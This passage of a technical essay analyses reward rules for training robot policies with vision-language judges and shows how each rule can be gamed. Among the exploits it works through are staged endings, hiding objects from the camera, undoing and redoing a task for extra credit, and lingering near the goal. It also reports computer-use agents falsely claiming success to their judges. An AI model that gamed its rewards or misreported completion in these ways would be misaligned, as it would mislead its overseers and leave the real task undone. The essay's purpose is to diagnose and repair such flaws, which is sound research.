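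Discarding groups whose episodes all receive the same reward makes this worse at the start of training. If a policy never succeeds and the judge passes 2% of failed episodes, about 85% of groups contain no accepted episode. The algorithm discards them and keeps sampling until it has a full batch. Every remaining group contains at least one false positive, so the whole update comes from judging errors. If clip-level errors raise the pass rate for failed episodes to 64%, about 97% of groups are kept, even though none of their episodes succeeded.

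The obvious objection is that random errors should cancel out, and to a large extent they do. A false positive that lands on a random episode reinforces slow movements in one group and fast ones in the next, with no overall direction. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers in the training of language models. In the simplest model of random errors, comparison within a group removes the false-positive rate from the average signal and shrinks what remains by a factor

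$$J = 1 - \text{false-positive rate} - \text{false-negative rate}.$$

With 64% of failures passing and no missed successes, $J$ is 0.36, so learning should be slower but still go in the right direction. In one of the reviewed experiments, a model trained on mathematics problems improved from 4.8% to 72.0% even though the checker's verdicts were reversed on 40% of the questions. It reached 75.9% with a perfect checker. A different model collapsed when only 30% were reversed, so models don't always tolerate this much error.

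Errors that the policy can reliably trigger are far more dangerous. In an experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. The initial error rate is a poor guide to this kind of harm. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that the harm depends mainly on how often the triggering behaviour appears at the start of training and how well that behaviour fits the real goal. In one comparison, a checker that accepted a smaller range of wrong answers, and so made fewer errors at first, led to worse results because all its errors lay on one side of the correct answer.

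Gupta and Joshi also report that a trigger that worked only half the time was not exploited, because its advantage was too small. These experiments concern text, but they suggest a danger for video, where the any-clip rule can make an unreliable trick reliable. If hiding the peg behind the gripper fools the judge in half of the clips, independently, a robot that does it in five clips passes 97% of the time, compared with 50% if only the last clip counted.

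### Reinforcement learning on the maximum

The theory of maximum rewards shows what else these rules encourage. Most reinforcement learning maximises the sum of the rewards $r$ collected along the way, and many algorithms estimate the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ with the Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\big].$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over what may happen, and the discount $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of the best continuation. Gottipati and colleagues replace the plus sign with a maximum:

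$$Q_{\max}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(r,\ \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\max}(s',a')\big)\big].$$

One experiment compares ordinary learning with maximum-reward learning on a small grid of gold mines. An agent can collect 27.5 in total along the bottom row, where no mine is worth more than 6, or 26.8 along the top row, which has a mine worth 9. In ten runs of each method, ordinary learning always chose the bottom row and maximum-reward learning always chose the top. During training, the maximum-reward agent crossed a middle row despite a penalty of 8 for entering it, because losses don't lower a maximum. A robot trained this way would similarly ignore a penalty for spilling on the way to a high-scoring clip.

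*To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) corrects a flaw in the new equation, which gives the right values only when chance plays no part because it ignores rewards already obtained. In the paper's example, an agent first receives a reward of 6, then chooses between a gamble that pays 12 or 0 and a safer option that pays 9 or 7, with equal probabilities in each case. If the first reward is ignored, the safer option looks better, with an average of 8 against 6. But the 6 already counts towards the maximum, so the agent still has 6 if the gamble pays 0. The gamble's true value is therefore the average of 12 and 6, which is 9, making it better than the safer option.

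The best action therefore depends on the highest reward so far. Veviurko and colleagues add this number, $y$, to the state. For an episode of fixed length and without discounting, their equation reduces to

$$V(s,y) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[\,V\big(s', \max(y,r)\big)\,\big], \qquad V(\text{end}, y) = y.$$

Under the any-clip rule, $y$ becomes 1 at the first accepted clip. No later reward can exceed 1, so $V(s,1) = 1$ in every state. Leaving the gear alone, knocking it off and throwing it across the room all have the same value, so undoing the result carries no penalty.

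The maximum rule can even favour putting a result at risk. Suppose a gear sits crookedly on its peg and the clip scores 0.6. If the robot jiggles it, half the time the gear settles and scores 0.9, and half the time it falls off and scores 0. Under the maximum rule, leaving it alone earns 0.6 and jiggling earns 0.75 on average, because the earlier 0.6 still counts if the gear falls. If the final score is used instead, jiggling earns only 0.45 on average.

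Veviurko and colleagues present this indifference as a strength. Their agent has "no incentive to stay in the local optima", so it leaves a mediocre position and looks for a better one. In two simulated tasks with a puck, their method learned to reach the goal while the ordinary version failed. They counted an attempt as successful if the puck reached the goal at any time, so the results don't show whether it stayed there. The indifference is useful for exploration, but it is a defect when the final state matters, as it does for a robot that has to leave the kitchen tidy.

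Undoing a success earns the robot no extra reward, but the way GRPO assigns credit can still encourage it. In WMPO's training objective, every action in an episode receives the same advantage, including those after the successful clip. If the robot fits the square and then happens to knock it off, training reinforces both actions. Over many episodes, the effects of random movements after success should average out if the policy can detect that the task is done. But holding still can take skill, and nothing in this setup trains the policy to do it.

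### Stopping at the first success

Some systems end an episode as soon as the judge sees a success, which might seem to avoid the problem. In fact, it is the any-clip rule under another name. Let $T$ be the first clip with a yes, or the last clip $N$ if there is none. An episode that stops at $T$ earns the verdict on its final clip, and

$$z_T = \max_{1 \le i \le N} z_i.$$

A reward that appears to check only the final clip becomes an any-clip reward when the same judge also decides when to stop. The episode stops as soon as a clip gets a yes, so it ends with a no only if no clip gets a yes.

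The practice dates back to at least 2019. In *Watch, Try, Learn* (2019), a simulated episode ended immediately upon success, and a grasp counted as soon as the object rose past a certain height. The simulator knew the object's position, so false positives weren't a concern, but a robot that would have dropped the object a moment later still got full credit. Wang and colleagues let the classifier scan an imagined episode up to the first accepted clip and discard the remaining frames. In *Dream to Remember* (2026), some imagined episodes end when a success classifier's confidence exceeds 0.90, partly to save time and partly to stop the system from collecting more reward after the task is done. The second reason is a good one when every successful step earns reward, because ending the episode limits how much a policy can gain by lingering. But it also lets one confident mistake end the episode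 in success.

Stopping the episode at the judge's first yes changes what the policy learns. The robot takes no actions after that point, so training cannot reinforce any, and the robot gets no practice in maintaining the result. When it later runs without a judge to stop it, its behaviour after success depends on its earlier training. An evaluation that also stops at the first success will not show problems with that behaviour.

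When an episode ends at the first accepted clip, false positives also cut off attempts that would have succeeded. If a policy would complete its task in the 50th clip and the judge wrongly accepts 2% of earlier clips, about 63% of episodes stop too early, assuming independent errors. In those episodes, the policy gets full reward for an unfinished task and no practice at the final steps, which are often the hardest.

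*CaPtain* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) takes more care in rewarding a language model that controls a robot. It judges success by the final state of the simulated scene, and the model earns full reward only if it also declares that it has finished. Declaring this too early brings a penalty of 0.3, and activity after the scene is solved brings a small penalty. An episode is stopped for a missed declaration only after all its goals have held for 15 of the model's turns. These rules encourage the model to recognise success and then leave the scene alone.

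### Do trained policies flicker?

The theory suggests that a policy trained on these rules could learn to flicker, passing briefly through states that the judge accepts without completing the task or keeping the result. No published experiment appears to have isolated this effect. To do so, researchers would need to train the same policy twice with the same judge and tasks, using the any-clip rule in one run and the endpoint rule in the other, and compare how often success lasts.

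The nearest evidence comes from studies designed to test something else. The cube data from Gürtler and colleagues show that brief success can be much easier to reach than lasting success, but not that an any-clip reward leads a policy to stop at brief success. Luo and colleagues observed reward hacking in a trained robot policy, but their reward came from the last frame. Zhu and colleagues trained on the any-clip rule and saw useful behaviour emerge, such as lifting a misaligned piece and trying again, but they don't report how often success lasted.

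The risk that a policy will exploit the judge itself has been known for longer. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) warns that a policy trained against a success classifier can learn to reach unfamiliar states that the classifier misclassifies as successes, unless its examples of failure cover every state the robot could reach. Under the any-clip rule, the robot needs to reach such a state only once per episode to earn the reward.

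The likelihood of flicker probably depends on the physics of the task. An apple dropped into a bowl stays there, so a policy that learns to get it in doesn't need to learn how to keep it there. A lifted cube falls unless the robot keeps its grip, and a pushed cube may slide past its target. In those tasks, reaching the goal and staying there are separate skills, and the any-clip and maximum rules reward only reaching it.

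## Rewarding the final clip, or the first and last together

Under an endpoint rule, a robot that fits the gear and then knocks it off gets no reward, because the last clip shows an empty peg. The rule therefore rewards keeping a result as well as reaching it. But it makes the whole reward depend on the final scene, which a policy can learn to arrange.

### What endpoint rules repair

In the data from Gürtler and colleagues, the weak pushing policy often moved the cube to its target but didn't keep it there. An endpoint reward would give nothing to about 85% of the episodes in which the cube reached the target, so training could favour pushes that leave the cube at rest. The rule also requires only one judgment per episode, so the judge has only one chance to wrongly accept a failed episode.

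The drawback is scarcer rewards. If only 1% of a policy's attempts end in success, about 92% of GRPO's groups of eight contain no success, so they give the policy nothing useful to learn from. A graded score for the ending can help. Lee and colleagues trained judges to predict either success or failure or the degree of progress from a video of the full episode, then used each as the reward on three simulated tasks. The progress rewards worked nearly as well as the simulator's own success signal, while the learned success-or-failure reward did much worse. For this reason, their RoboReward judges score the final state from 1 to 5. The risk is that a graded score also rewards endings that only come close to success.

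### Staged endings

The best-known staged scene predates today's vision-language judges and comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). A person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal. The system fits a reward function to these choices and trains the policy on it. In one simulated task, a robot that was meant to grasp objects learned to put its gripper between the camera and an object, which looked like a successful grasp. The team fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

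OpenAI did not use an endpoint rule, and the evaluators were people. Still, the example shows how little a policy needs in order to look successful. A camera records the direction of a point but not its distance. In a simple camera, a point at horizontal position $X$, height $Y$ and distance $Z$ appears in the image at

$$(u, v) = \left(c\,\frac{X}{Z},\; c\,\frac{Y}{Z}\right),$$

where $c$ is a constant of the lens. Doubling $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ leaves the image position unchanged, so all points on one line of sight land on the same spot. An 8 cm gripper halfway between the camera and the object hides a strip 16 cm wide at the object's distance.

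Shadows and apparent size give some clues to depth, but movement gives better ones. If the arm rises and the object stays on the table, the robot wasn't holding it. An endpoint rule ignores that evidence unless it falls within the last clip. A last clip that runs for several seconds and shows the arm moving away should be harder to fake than a single final frame. A second camera should help too, because a gripper that only appears to hold the object from one angle usually won't appear to from another.

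A robot can also stage an ending by holding the object where it should have left it. Lee and colleagues describe an episode in which the task was to pick up a toy monkey and move it onto a yellow towel. In the final frame, the robot appeared to be holding the monkey above the towel, yet the judge, a Google DeepMind model trained on robotics data called Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, scored the episode 5 out of 5. The researchers had given the model the video and instructed it to score the final state. When they prompted it to describe the video, its output described the gripper lowering the toy and placing it on the cloth.

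The same model gave 5 out of 5 to an episode in which the gripper slumped beside a drawer that stayed closed. It described the fingers closing around the handle and pulling. In a third episode, the robot did open the drawer, but the model gave it only 2. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model fills gaps in what it sees with a typical sequence of events. A policy could exploit this by doing the first half of a familiar action and letting the model fill in the rest.

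Their training results fit this concern but do not confirm it. They trained a real robot arm on the monkey task with three sources of reward and tested each policy in 20 trials. Success rose from 5% to 75% with human rewards, to 50% with their own 8-billion-parameter judge, and to only 10% with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. They observed the judging error with the hovering toy, and a policy may have learned to exploit it, but they don't report how often the trained policies left the monkey in the air.

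A graded score can encourage hovering even if the judge sees the scene correctly. Lee and colleagues created and checked their training labels using guidelines that list holding or releasing the gripper at the end as a requirement that can be minor. Missing one minor requirement gives a score of 4. This is sensible for measuring progress, but if the score is used as a reward, a successful release adds only one point, and letting go is when a badly placed object falls. Suppose a successful release scores 5 and a fall scores 2. If the robot's releases succeed with probability $q$, letting go scores $5q + 2(1-q)$ on average. This exceeds 4 only when $q$ is above two-thirds, so a policy with a lower success rate would earn more by never opening its gripper.

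A staged ending need not hide anything. In the drawer experiments by Luo and colleagues, where the reward was the judge's success probability at the last frame, an open drawer was in plain view, but it was the wrong one. The researchers later ran their simulation-trained policies on a real robot arm, with 120 trials for each condition:

| Policy | Opened the right drawer | Opened only the wrong drawer |
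|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on the judge's score | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's measure of completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The judge-trained policy opened the wrong drawer nearly three times as often as the starting policy. The same group trained a simulated robot to stack a bright red cube on a block, with a decoy cube nearby. In one of three arrangements, stacks of the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%. These are the clearest cases of a policy learning to produce endings that the judge wrongly scored as successes. They show that relying on the final scene is risky when the judge confuses the right object with a similar one, but another rule using the same judge might have failed too.

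Schroeder and colleagues identified other scenes that might fool a judge. Across all the judges they examined, they found repeated errors about objects whose state was unclear because the view was incomplete, and moderate scores for robots that were close to the goal or lined up with it but hadn't finished. When general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini were the judges, training failed mainly because policies found behaviour that raised the predicted progress without solving the task. The judges in the study scored progress during the episode, so these errors do not depend on an endpoint rule. But a policy under an endpoint rule would need to produce such a scene only once, at a predictable time.

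### What the last clip leaves out

A robot can knock over a glass while putting a mug on a shelf, or drag the mug across a surface it was supposed to avoid. If the last clip shows only the mug on the shelf, an endpoint reward will be the same as if the robot had been careful. If the careless route is easier to learn, training will tend to find it first.

The most detailed evidence on judges that see only the end of a run comes from research on agents that operate computers by clicking and typing. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges on 1,019 recorded runs that people had checked in full. By default, each judge saw the last five screenshots and a written record of the agent's actions and reasoning, so it had more information than a judge that sees only a final clip.

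Even so, the judges were poor at noticing seemingly harmless actions outside the task. People flagged which of the 440 successful runs included any action outside the task. The flagged actions were all classed as having negligible effects or as reversed by the agent before the end. The best judge scored 58.7% at separating these runs from the clean ones, where giving every run the same mark would score 50%. Most judges gave the top mark almost regardless of what had happened. A final screenshot is unlikely to show a change the agent has already reversed, although the written record should have given the judges a chance to catch it.

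Accuracy also fell on longer tasks. Sun and colleagues compared eight judges' verdicts on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, with the results of its hand-written checking programs. For runs longer than 16 steps, accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.57 and the false-positive rate rose from 0.20 to 0.37. Overall, 88% of the judges' errors were false positives. The researchers' explanation is that the last five screenshots cannot confirm that a long task was completed.

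That explanation is plausible, but their other tests give reason to doubt that missing screenshots are the main problem. On their own benchmark, varying the number of final screenshots from one to 16 changed accuracy by only two or three percentage points, with no trend. Removing the written record lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average. The judges seem to have relied largely on the agent's own account, and an agent that has failed may still write that it has finished. In two-thirds of all judging errors, the judge accepted an unfinished task. Long tasks may also be harder to judge for other reasons, and the benchmark's checking programs make mistakes too. The OSWorld figures therefore show that judges of this kind become less reliable as tasks get longer, but not how much of the decline comes from seeing only the end.

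A closing statement that falsely claims success is a verbal form of staged ending. The agents in these runs were not trained against the judges, so the false positives came from ordinary failures and unfounded claims of success. Training against the judges would reward agents for making such claims more often and more convincingly.

Some work leaves no visible trace. A screw tightened to the correct torque can look the same as one turned by hand, and a disinfected table can look the same as an untouched one. An endpoint judge can't tell these cases apart, so the expected reward is the same whether or not the robot did the work. With even a small penalty per step, skipping the work earns more. A more accurate judge can't fix this, because the information isn't in the clip. A strict judge can leave a policy that did the work unrewarded. Sun and colleagues found that judges sometimes rejected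 successful runs because the final state did not visibly confirm the success.

### Adding the first clip

The first-and-last rule used by Du and colleagues withholds credit for a gear that was already on the peg when the episode began. The rule still helps when the judge is imperfect. Suppose the judge fails to detect a correctly fitted gear in 10% of clips, with independent errors across clips. If the gear starts in place and the robot does nothing, an endpoint rule rewards the episode 90% of the time. The first-and-last rule rewards it only when the judge fails to detect the gear in the first clip and detects it in the last, which happens 9% of the time ($0.1 \times 0.9$).

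But the first clip is part of the episode, and the policy can act during it. The table below shows the rewards for several behaviours when the judge correctly reports what is visible. As in Du and colleagues' labels, a clip gets a yes if the gear goes on once and stays on, and a no if the gear comes off.

| What the robot does | First clip | Last clip | Endpoint reward | First-and-last reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
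| Fits a loose gear later in the episode | No | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves a gear that was already fitted | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Removes a fitted gear in the first clip, then refits it | No | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Hides a fitted gear in the first clip, then moves aside | No | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Fits a loose gear during the first clip | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0 |

The third row is an exploit that rewards the robot for undoing a finished task and redoing it. If the gear starts in place, leaving it there earns 0, while removing and replacing it earns 1. This follows from the formula alone, and nobody has reported a policy learning it. Whether a policy would learn it depends on the task. Refitting a gear is as hard as fitting it the first time, but closing a drawer after pulling it open may be easy.

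The fourth row, also a deduction, requires less skill because the robot never has to touch the gear. It covers the peg with its gripper at the start, when a "no" helps it, and uncovers the peg before the end, so the final scene is genuine.

In the last row, the robot succeeds but the rule gives it no reward. Du and colleagues used seven-second clips, so a robot that fitted the gear within seven seconds would get a yes on the first clip and no reward. Training would therefore teach it to wait until the first clip had ended before fitting the gear. In an episode of only one clip, the first and last verdicts are the same, so the reward, $(1 - z)z$, is always 0.

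The fix is to judge the starting scene before the robot moves. The policy then cannot change or hide anything in the image used to decide whether the task was already done. If it was, the system can reset the scene or assign a different task. Removing a gear and refitting it would no longer earn a reward, and a robot that worked quickly would keep its reward. The starting image still has to show the relevant object, since a gear hidden behind something else would make a finished task look unfinished.

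Comparing only the start and end also gives the judge little information. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, used GPT-4o to decide whether robots had succeeded, and in an early version showed it only the first and last frames. Its accuracy on simulator videos from four groups of LIBERO tasks was 59%, 63%, 71% and 83%, which they describe as significantly lower than when they showed it the entire video. In the group where two frames gave 71%, the later version recognised 95% of successes and produced very few false positives.

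Part of that improvement may come from the wording of the question. Quevedo and colleagues present the result as a lesson in writing prompts, and their published whole-video prompt told GPT-4o to ignore exact object identities when the picture was too coarse to show them. Their test also differs from the rule discussed here. GPT-4o saw two still frames together, whereas Du and colleagues' judge, which was highly accurate on gear insertion, judged two seven-second clips separately. Two clips may be enough for a specialised model even though two stills are weak evidence for a general-purpose one.

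In *OSReward*, showing judges the first screenshot and the last two, instead of the last five, changed average accuracy by less than half a point. Each change to the screenshots still reversed 5% to 7% of individual verdicts, but asking the same judge again with some randomness in its answers reversed 6% to 9%. Seeing the starting screen apparently did little to correct the judges' leniency on those computer tasks.

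### When the policy chooses the ending

Many agents decide for themselves when they have finished. This saves time, and recognising that a job is done is often part of the job. Under an endpoint rule, however, it also lets the policy choose which clip will determine its reward. If the policy stops at clip $T$, and could have continued up to clip $N$, then

$$z_T \le \max_{1 \le i \le N} z_i.$$

The two sides are equal if the policy ends the episode on an accepted clip whenever one comes up. An endpoint reward then has the same loophole as the any-clip rule. The same is true if the judge ends the episode at the first clip it accepts.

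The better a policy can predict the judge's score, the more it gains from choosing when to stop. If it can see the score during the episode, it can continue until a clip passes and then stop. With independent errors on 2% of clips, a failed attempt of up to 50 clips would then pass 64% of the time. If the policy can't see the score and the errors are unrelated to anything it can observe, choosing when to stop doesn't help, and failed attempts still pass 2% of the time.

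Most cases probably lie in between, because the policy often sees much the same images as the judge and learns which endings pay. Suppose half of the judge's errors happen when the gripper covers the peg, and this is the case in 5% of the clips from failed attempts. The judge's error rate in those clips is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.02}{0.05} = 20\%.$$

A policy that learns to stop only when its gripper covers the peg gets a false reward ten times as often as one that stops at random. It doesn't need to learn to cover the peg, because if each clip has an independent 5% chance of showing the peg covered, 92% of 50-clip attempts will include at least one such clip.

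A policy that can choose when to stop can also earn reward for a brief success, even if the judge makes no errors. If the weak pushing policy in Gürtler and colleagues' data could end the episode while the cube was passing through the target, it could raise the share of its episodes that are rewarded from about 12% to as much as 78% without learning to control the cube any better. The 78% is an upper limit derived from recordings of policies that did not choose when to stop, and a judge that saw a clip of several seconds might notice that the cube was still moving.

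The published training recipe for Robometer instead ends the episode when the judge's success probability exceeds 0.6. It also penalizes every step and rewards progress. Luo and colleagues applied that threshold to recorded drawer episodes and found that it would have stopped 89% of those in which the robot opened the wrong drawer, but only 73% of the real successes. Training with the full recipe raised success by 5.7 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.1. The recipe combines several kinds of reward, so the stopping rule may account for only part of the increase.

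A designer can let the policy signal when to stop without letting the signal determine which footage is judged. After the signal, the system could move the arm out of view, keep filming for a fixed time, and judge only the new footage. By then, a sliding cube would have left the target, and a toy held above a towel would have fallen onto or beside it. This would not help with the wrong drawer, which would still be open and look right to the judge.

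Fixing the length of every episode also removes the choice, but a policy that can tell the time may still arrange for the cube to cross the target in the last clip. Ending episodes at a random time makes that harder. If the final clip is equally likely to be any of the $N$ clips, and the policy has no warning, its expected reward for a given course of events is

$$\mathbb{E}[z_T] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i,$$

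which is the average of the clip verdicts. The policy then does best by reaching the goal early and staying there. But some episodes will end before even a good policy could have finished, so a designer would probably randomise only the last part of the episode.

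## Adding up clip scores or progress gains

A designer can judge every clip and add up the results instead of ending episodes at a random time. Some judges also score progress, from 0 for the starting scene to 1 for a finished task, so a rule can reward each gain as it happens. Both approaches give the training algorithm more to learn from than a single verdict. But some versions give more reward for delaying the finish, or for undoing work and redoing it.

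### Rewarding time

The sum of the verdicts, $\sum_i z_i$, counts the clips that the judge accepts. With an accurate judge and episodes of equal length, it rewards reaching the goal early and staying there, which suits a task such as holding a cube in the air. Random false positives also do less damage than under the any-clip rule. If the judge wrongly accepts 2% of clips, a failed 50-clip episode earns a fiftieth of the maximum reward on average, whereas the any-clip rule gives it full reward 64% of the time. But GRPO can cancel part of this benefit. When all eight attempts in a group fail, GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the small spread of the rewards, so it still strongly reinforces the attempt with the most judging errors.

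Adding up partial scores can let a long near miss outscore a late success. Suppose one robot holds a mug just above a shelf and scores 0.7 in all 20 clips of an episode, for a total of 14. Another takes 12 clips to position the mug, scoring 0.3 in each, and then leaves it on the shelf for the other eight, scoring 1 in each, for a total of 11.6. Counting each clip that scores above 0.5 as one success widens the gap to 20 against 8.

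The sum can even make finishing a mistake. Suppose success ends the episode, and a robot could finish now with $n$ clips left. Finishing pays 1. Waiting in a state that scores $q$ pays $qn$, so waiting pays more whenever

$$n > \frac{1}{q}.$$

Waiting earns more than finishing immediately if at least three clips remain and each clip spent waiting scores 0.5, or if at least eleven remain and each scores 0.1. The agent earns the most by waiting and finishing in the last clip. Without a time limit, waiting forever is worth $q/(1-\gamma)$, where $q$ is the score for each clip spent waiting and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. At $\gamma = 0.99$, that exceeds the reward of 1 for finishing immediately whenever $q$ is above 0.01.

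*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that predicts the probability of eventual success. Because probabilities are never negative, adding them up would give longer episodes more reward even if the robot made no progress. The paper therefore sets the reward for each clip to $p_i - 1$, where $p_i$ is the clip's predicted probability of success, so the reward is negative whenever that probability is below 1.

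Robometer's reward for training on a real robot has nearly the same form. Liang and colleagues give −1 at every step before success and 0 at success, then add the progress score, so only the last step of a successful episode can earn a positive reward. For a two-stage task, they subtract 2 per step in the first stage and 1 in the second. The progress score drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 when the robot moves to the second stage, so if the penalties were equal, the robot would lose less per step by staying at the end of the first.

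Subtracting 1 from each clip's score helps only if the subtraction stops when the robot finishes the task. Over $T$ clips, the total is $\sum_i p_i - T$. If all episodes have the same length, each loses the same amount, and the robot hovering with its mug still ranks first. If a failure can also stop the subtraction, perhaps because the system resets when an object falls off the table, failing quickly may earn the highest total. A success after 40 clips with an average score of 0.4 earns −24, while a fall after five clips with an average score of 0.1 earns −4.5. Also subtracting 1 for each unused clip in a failed episode would remove that incentive.

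Taking the mean instead of the sum removes the automatic benefit of a longer episode, but a robot can still gain by lingering, because any extra clip that scores above the current mean raises it. A robot whose scores climb evenly from 0.1 to 1 over ten clips, and then stops, averages 0.55. If it stays at 0.9 for 40 clips instead of finishing, it averages about 0.83. The top-$k$ mean limits the gain from lingering to $k$ clips, but those clips can come from anywhere in the episode, so briefly reaching the goal $k$ times counts as much as staying there for $k$ clips.

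In a nut-assembly experiment by Gumbsch and colleagues, the reward rose but the policy never completed the task. At every step, in episodes of up to 100 steps, the judge assessed the video so far and gave a reward of 1 if its answer was yes. On clips from three demonstrations, it answered yes for 5.3% of clips in which the nut was not yet in place, but for only 0.6% of clips in which it was. An unfinished step therefore received about nine times as much reward, on average, as a finished one.

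A judge this poor would mislead a policy under any rule, so the experiment does not show how much harm the summing did. The researchers used per-step rewards only here, to make the effect of false positives easier to see. Their method, Demo2Reward, uses a second model to rewrite the judge's instructions until the judge makes fewer mistakes on the demonstrations. On the nut task, it eliminated the false positives in those clips, but the judge then recognised only 14.9% of the clips that showed a finished task. Such a strict judge would be less of a problem under a sum than under an endpoint rule, because a nut that stayed in place for 20 steps would still be rewarded about three times.

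### Rewarding each gain

A designer who wants to stop paying for time might pay only when the verdict changes from no to yes. With $z_0 = 0$, the reward is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{N} (1 - z_{i-1})\,z_i.$$

The verdicts 0 1 1 1 1 1 give a reward of 1, but 0 1 0 1 0 1 give a reward of 3. The any-clip rule doesn't penalize undoing a success, but this rule also lets the agent earn another reward by succeeding again.

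A policy may not need to undo anything to collect extra reward, because an inconsistent judge also changes its verdict. If a finished task stays in view for 50 clips and the judge recognises it in 90% of them, independently, the verdict switches to yes about five times. If the judge recognises it in only half of the clips, the verdict switches to yes about 13 times. The rule therefore gives the most reward for scenes near the judge's threshold.

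Rewarding every increase in a progress score has the same defect. Let $P_i$ be the progress score after clip $i$, and $P_0$ the score before the robot moves. A rule that pays for gains and ignores losses gives

$$R_+ = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(0,\,P_i - P_{i-1}).$$

Suppose a robot raises its progress from 0 to 0.8, then three times lets it fall to 0.3 and restores it. If the reward adds up gains and ignores losses, the first climb adds 0.8 and each recovery adds 0.5, for a total of 2.3. A robot that completes the task directly gets 1, so the first robot gets more than twice as much without ever finishing. Repeating the loop would increase its reward further.

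The size of the loophole is easy to calculate. Total gains minus total losses equal the overall change in progress, so if $L$ is the sum of all the losses,

$$R_+ = (P_N - P_0) + L.$$

The rule rewards the robot's net progress and adds a bonus equal to all the progress it lost during the episode. In the example, the net progress is 0.8 and the losses are 1.5.

Noise in the score has the same effect as repeatedly losing and regaining progress. If a judge's scores for an unchanging scene have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, each clip adds $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$ to the episode reward on average. With $\sigma = 0.05$, a robot that stands still for 200 clips earns about 5.6, more than five times the reward for completing the task.

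Agents outside robotics have exploited similar rewards. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, mention a racing agent that learned to collect points by looping endlessly through checkpoints instead of finishing the race. They attribute many such cases to designers misjudging how small rewards add up.

Their remedy is to learn a correction from human preferences. People compare an episode from the policy trained on the flawed reward with one from a reference policy. The system then adjusts the reward for each transition from one state to the next, mainly by lowering rewards in the episode people liked less. If the racing agent's first and tenth passes through a checkpoint looked like the same transition, the correction could not reward only the first, but it could penalize the move that takes the agent back.

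### Charging for losses or paying only for new highs

The most direct repair is to subtract losses at the same rate as the rule pays for gains. The total then simplifies:

$$(P_1 - P_0) + (P_2 - P_1) + \dots + (P_N - P_{N-1}) = P_N - P_0.$$

Every score between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Undoing and redoing now earns nothing, however often the robot repeats it.

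The sum of progress gains depends only on the initial and final scores, so this is an endpoint rule with a graded score. It has the same weaknesses as other endpoint rules, including staged endings.

Spreading the reward over the episode can still speed up learning with some algorithms. A method that credits each action with the rewards that follow it can learn sooner which movement dropped the gear. WMPO's form of GRPO computes a single advantage for the whole episode, so signed gains would have exactly the same effect as a single reward of $P_N - P_0$ at the end.

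Another repair pays only when progress exceeds its previous best. Let $M_i$ be the highest score from $P_0$ to $P_i$. The rule pays $M_i - M_{i-1}$ for each clip, and these payments telescope too:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} (M_i - M_{i-1}) = M_N - P_0.$$

This is the maximum rule minus the starting score. It pays nothing for regaining lost ground, but it keeps both of the maximum rule's loopholes. The three ways of rewarding progress compare as follows:

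| Progress during the episode | Gains only | Gains minus losses | New highs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 0 to 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Rises to 0.8, then falls to 0.3 and recovers three times | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Does the same, then rises to 1 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Rises to 1, then falls to 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The closest experimental test of a rule against repeated credit used text rather than video. In *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained language models to do household tasks in the ALFWorld simulator. Their method, SCPO, gives partial credit to useful steps in failed attempts. A step earns credit if it is similar enough to a step in a successful attempt at the same task. The matching step must also come later in the successful attempt than any already credited, so no step there can be used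 for credit twice.

When Xu and colleagues allowed repeated credit, average success fell from 93.7% to 90.1%. The largest drops were from 88.6% to 66.5% on one family of tasks and from 90.9% to 77.8% on tasks that required placing two objects. They attribute the fall to repetition, since an agent can keep earning credit for matching the same stage of a successful attempt without getting any further.

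The evidence for that explanation is weak. Each figure averages three training runs, with standard deviations of 4.1 and 1.6 points, so the overall difference is only about 1.4 times its standard error. Success rose on three of the six families. Even with repeated credit, the agents did better than the 86.7% published for the underlying method without any such credit.

SCPO normally considers the steps of a failed attempt out of chronological order. In another test, it processed them in order, which is closer to rewarding new highs in a video. Success was 90.4%, almost the same as with repeated credit. SCPO's design may also have limited the damage from repeated credit, because the extra credit went only to steps in failed attempts and could not turn a failure into a success.

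### Potential-based shaping

Signed gains are closely related to potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It is a way to add intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best. The designer chooses a function $\Phi(s)$, called the potential, that assigns a number to each state $s$. A progress score could serve as the potential. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the task's own reward $r$ plus a shaping term:

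$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted shaping terms telescope:

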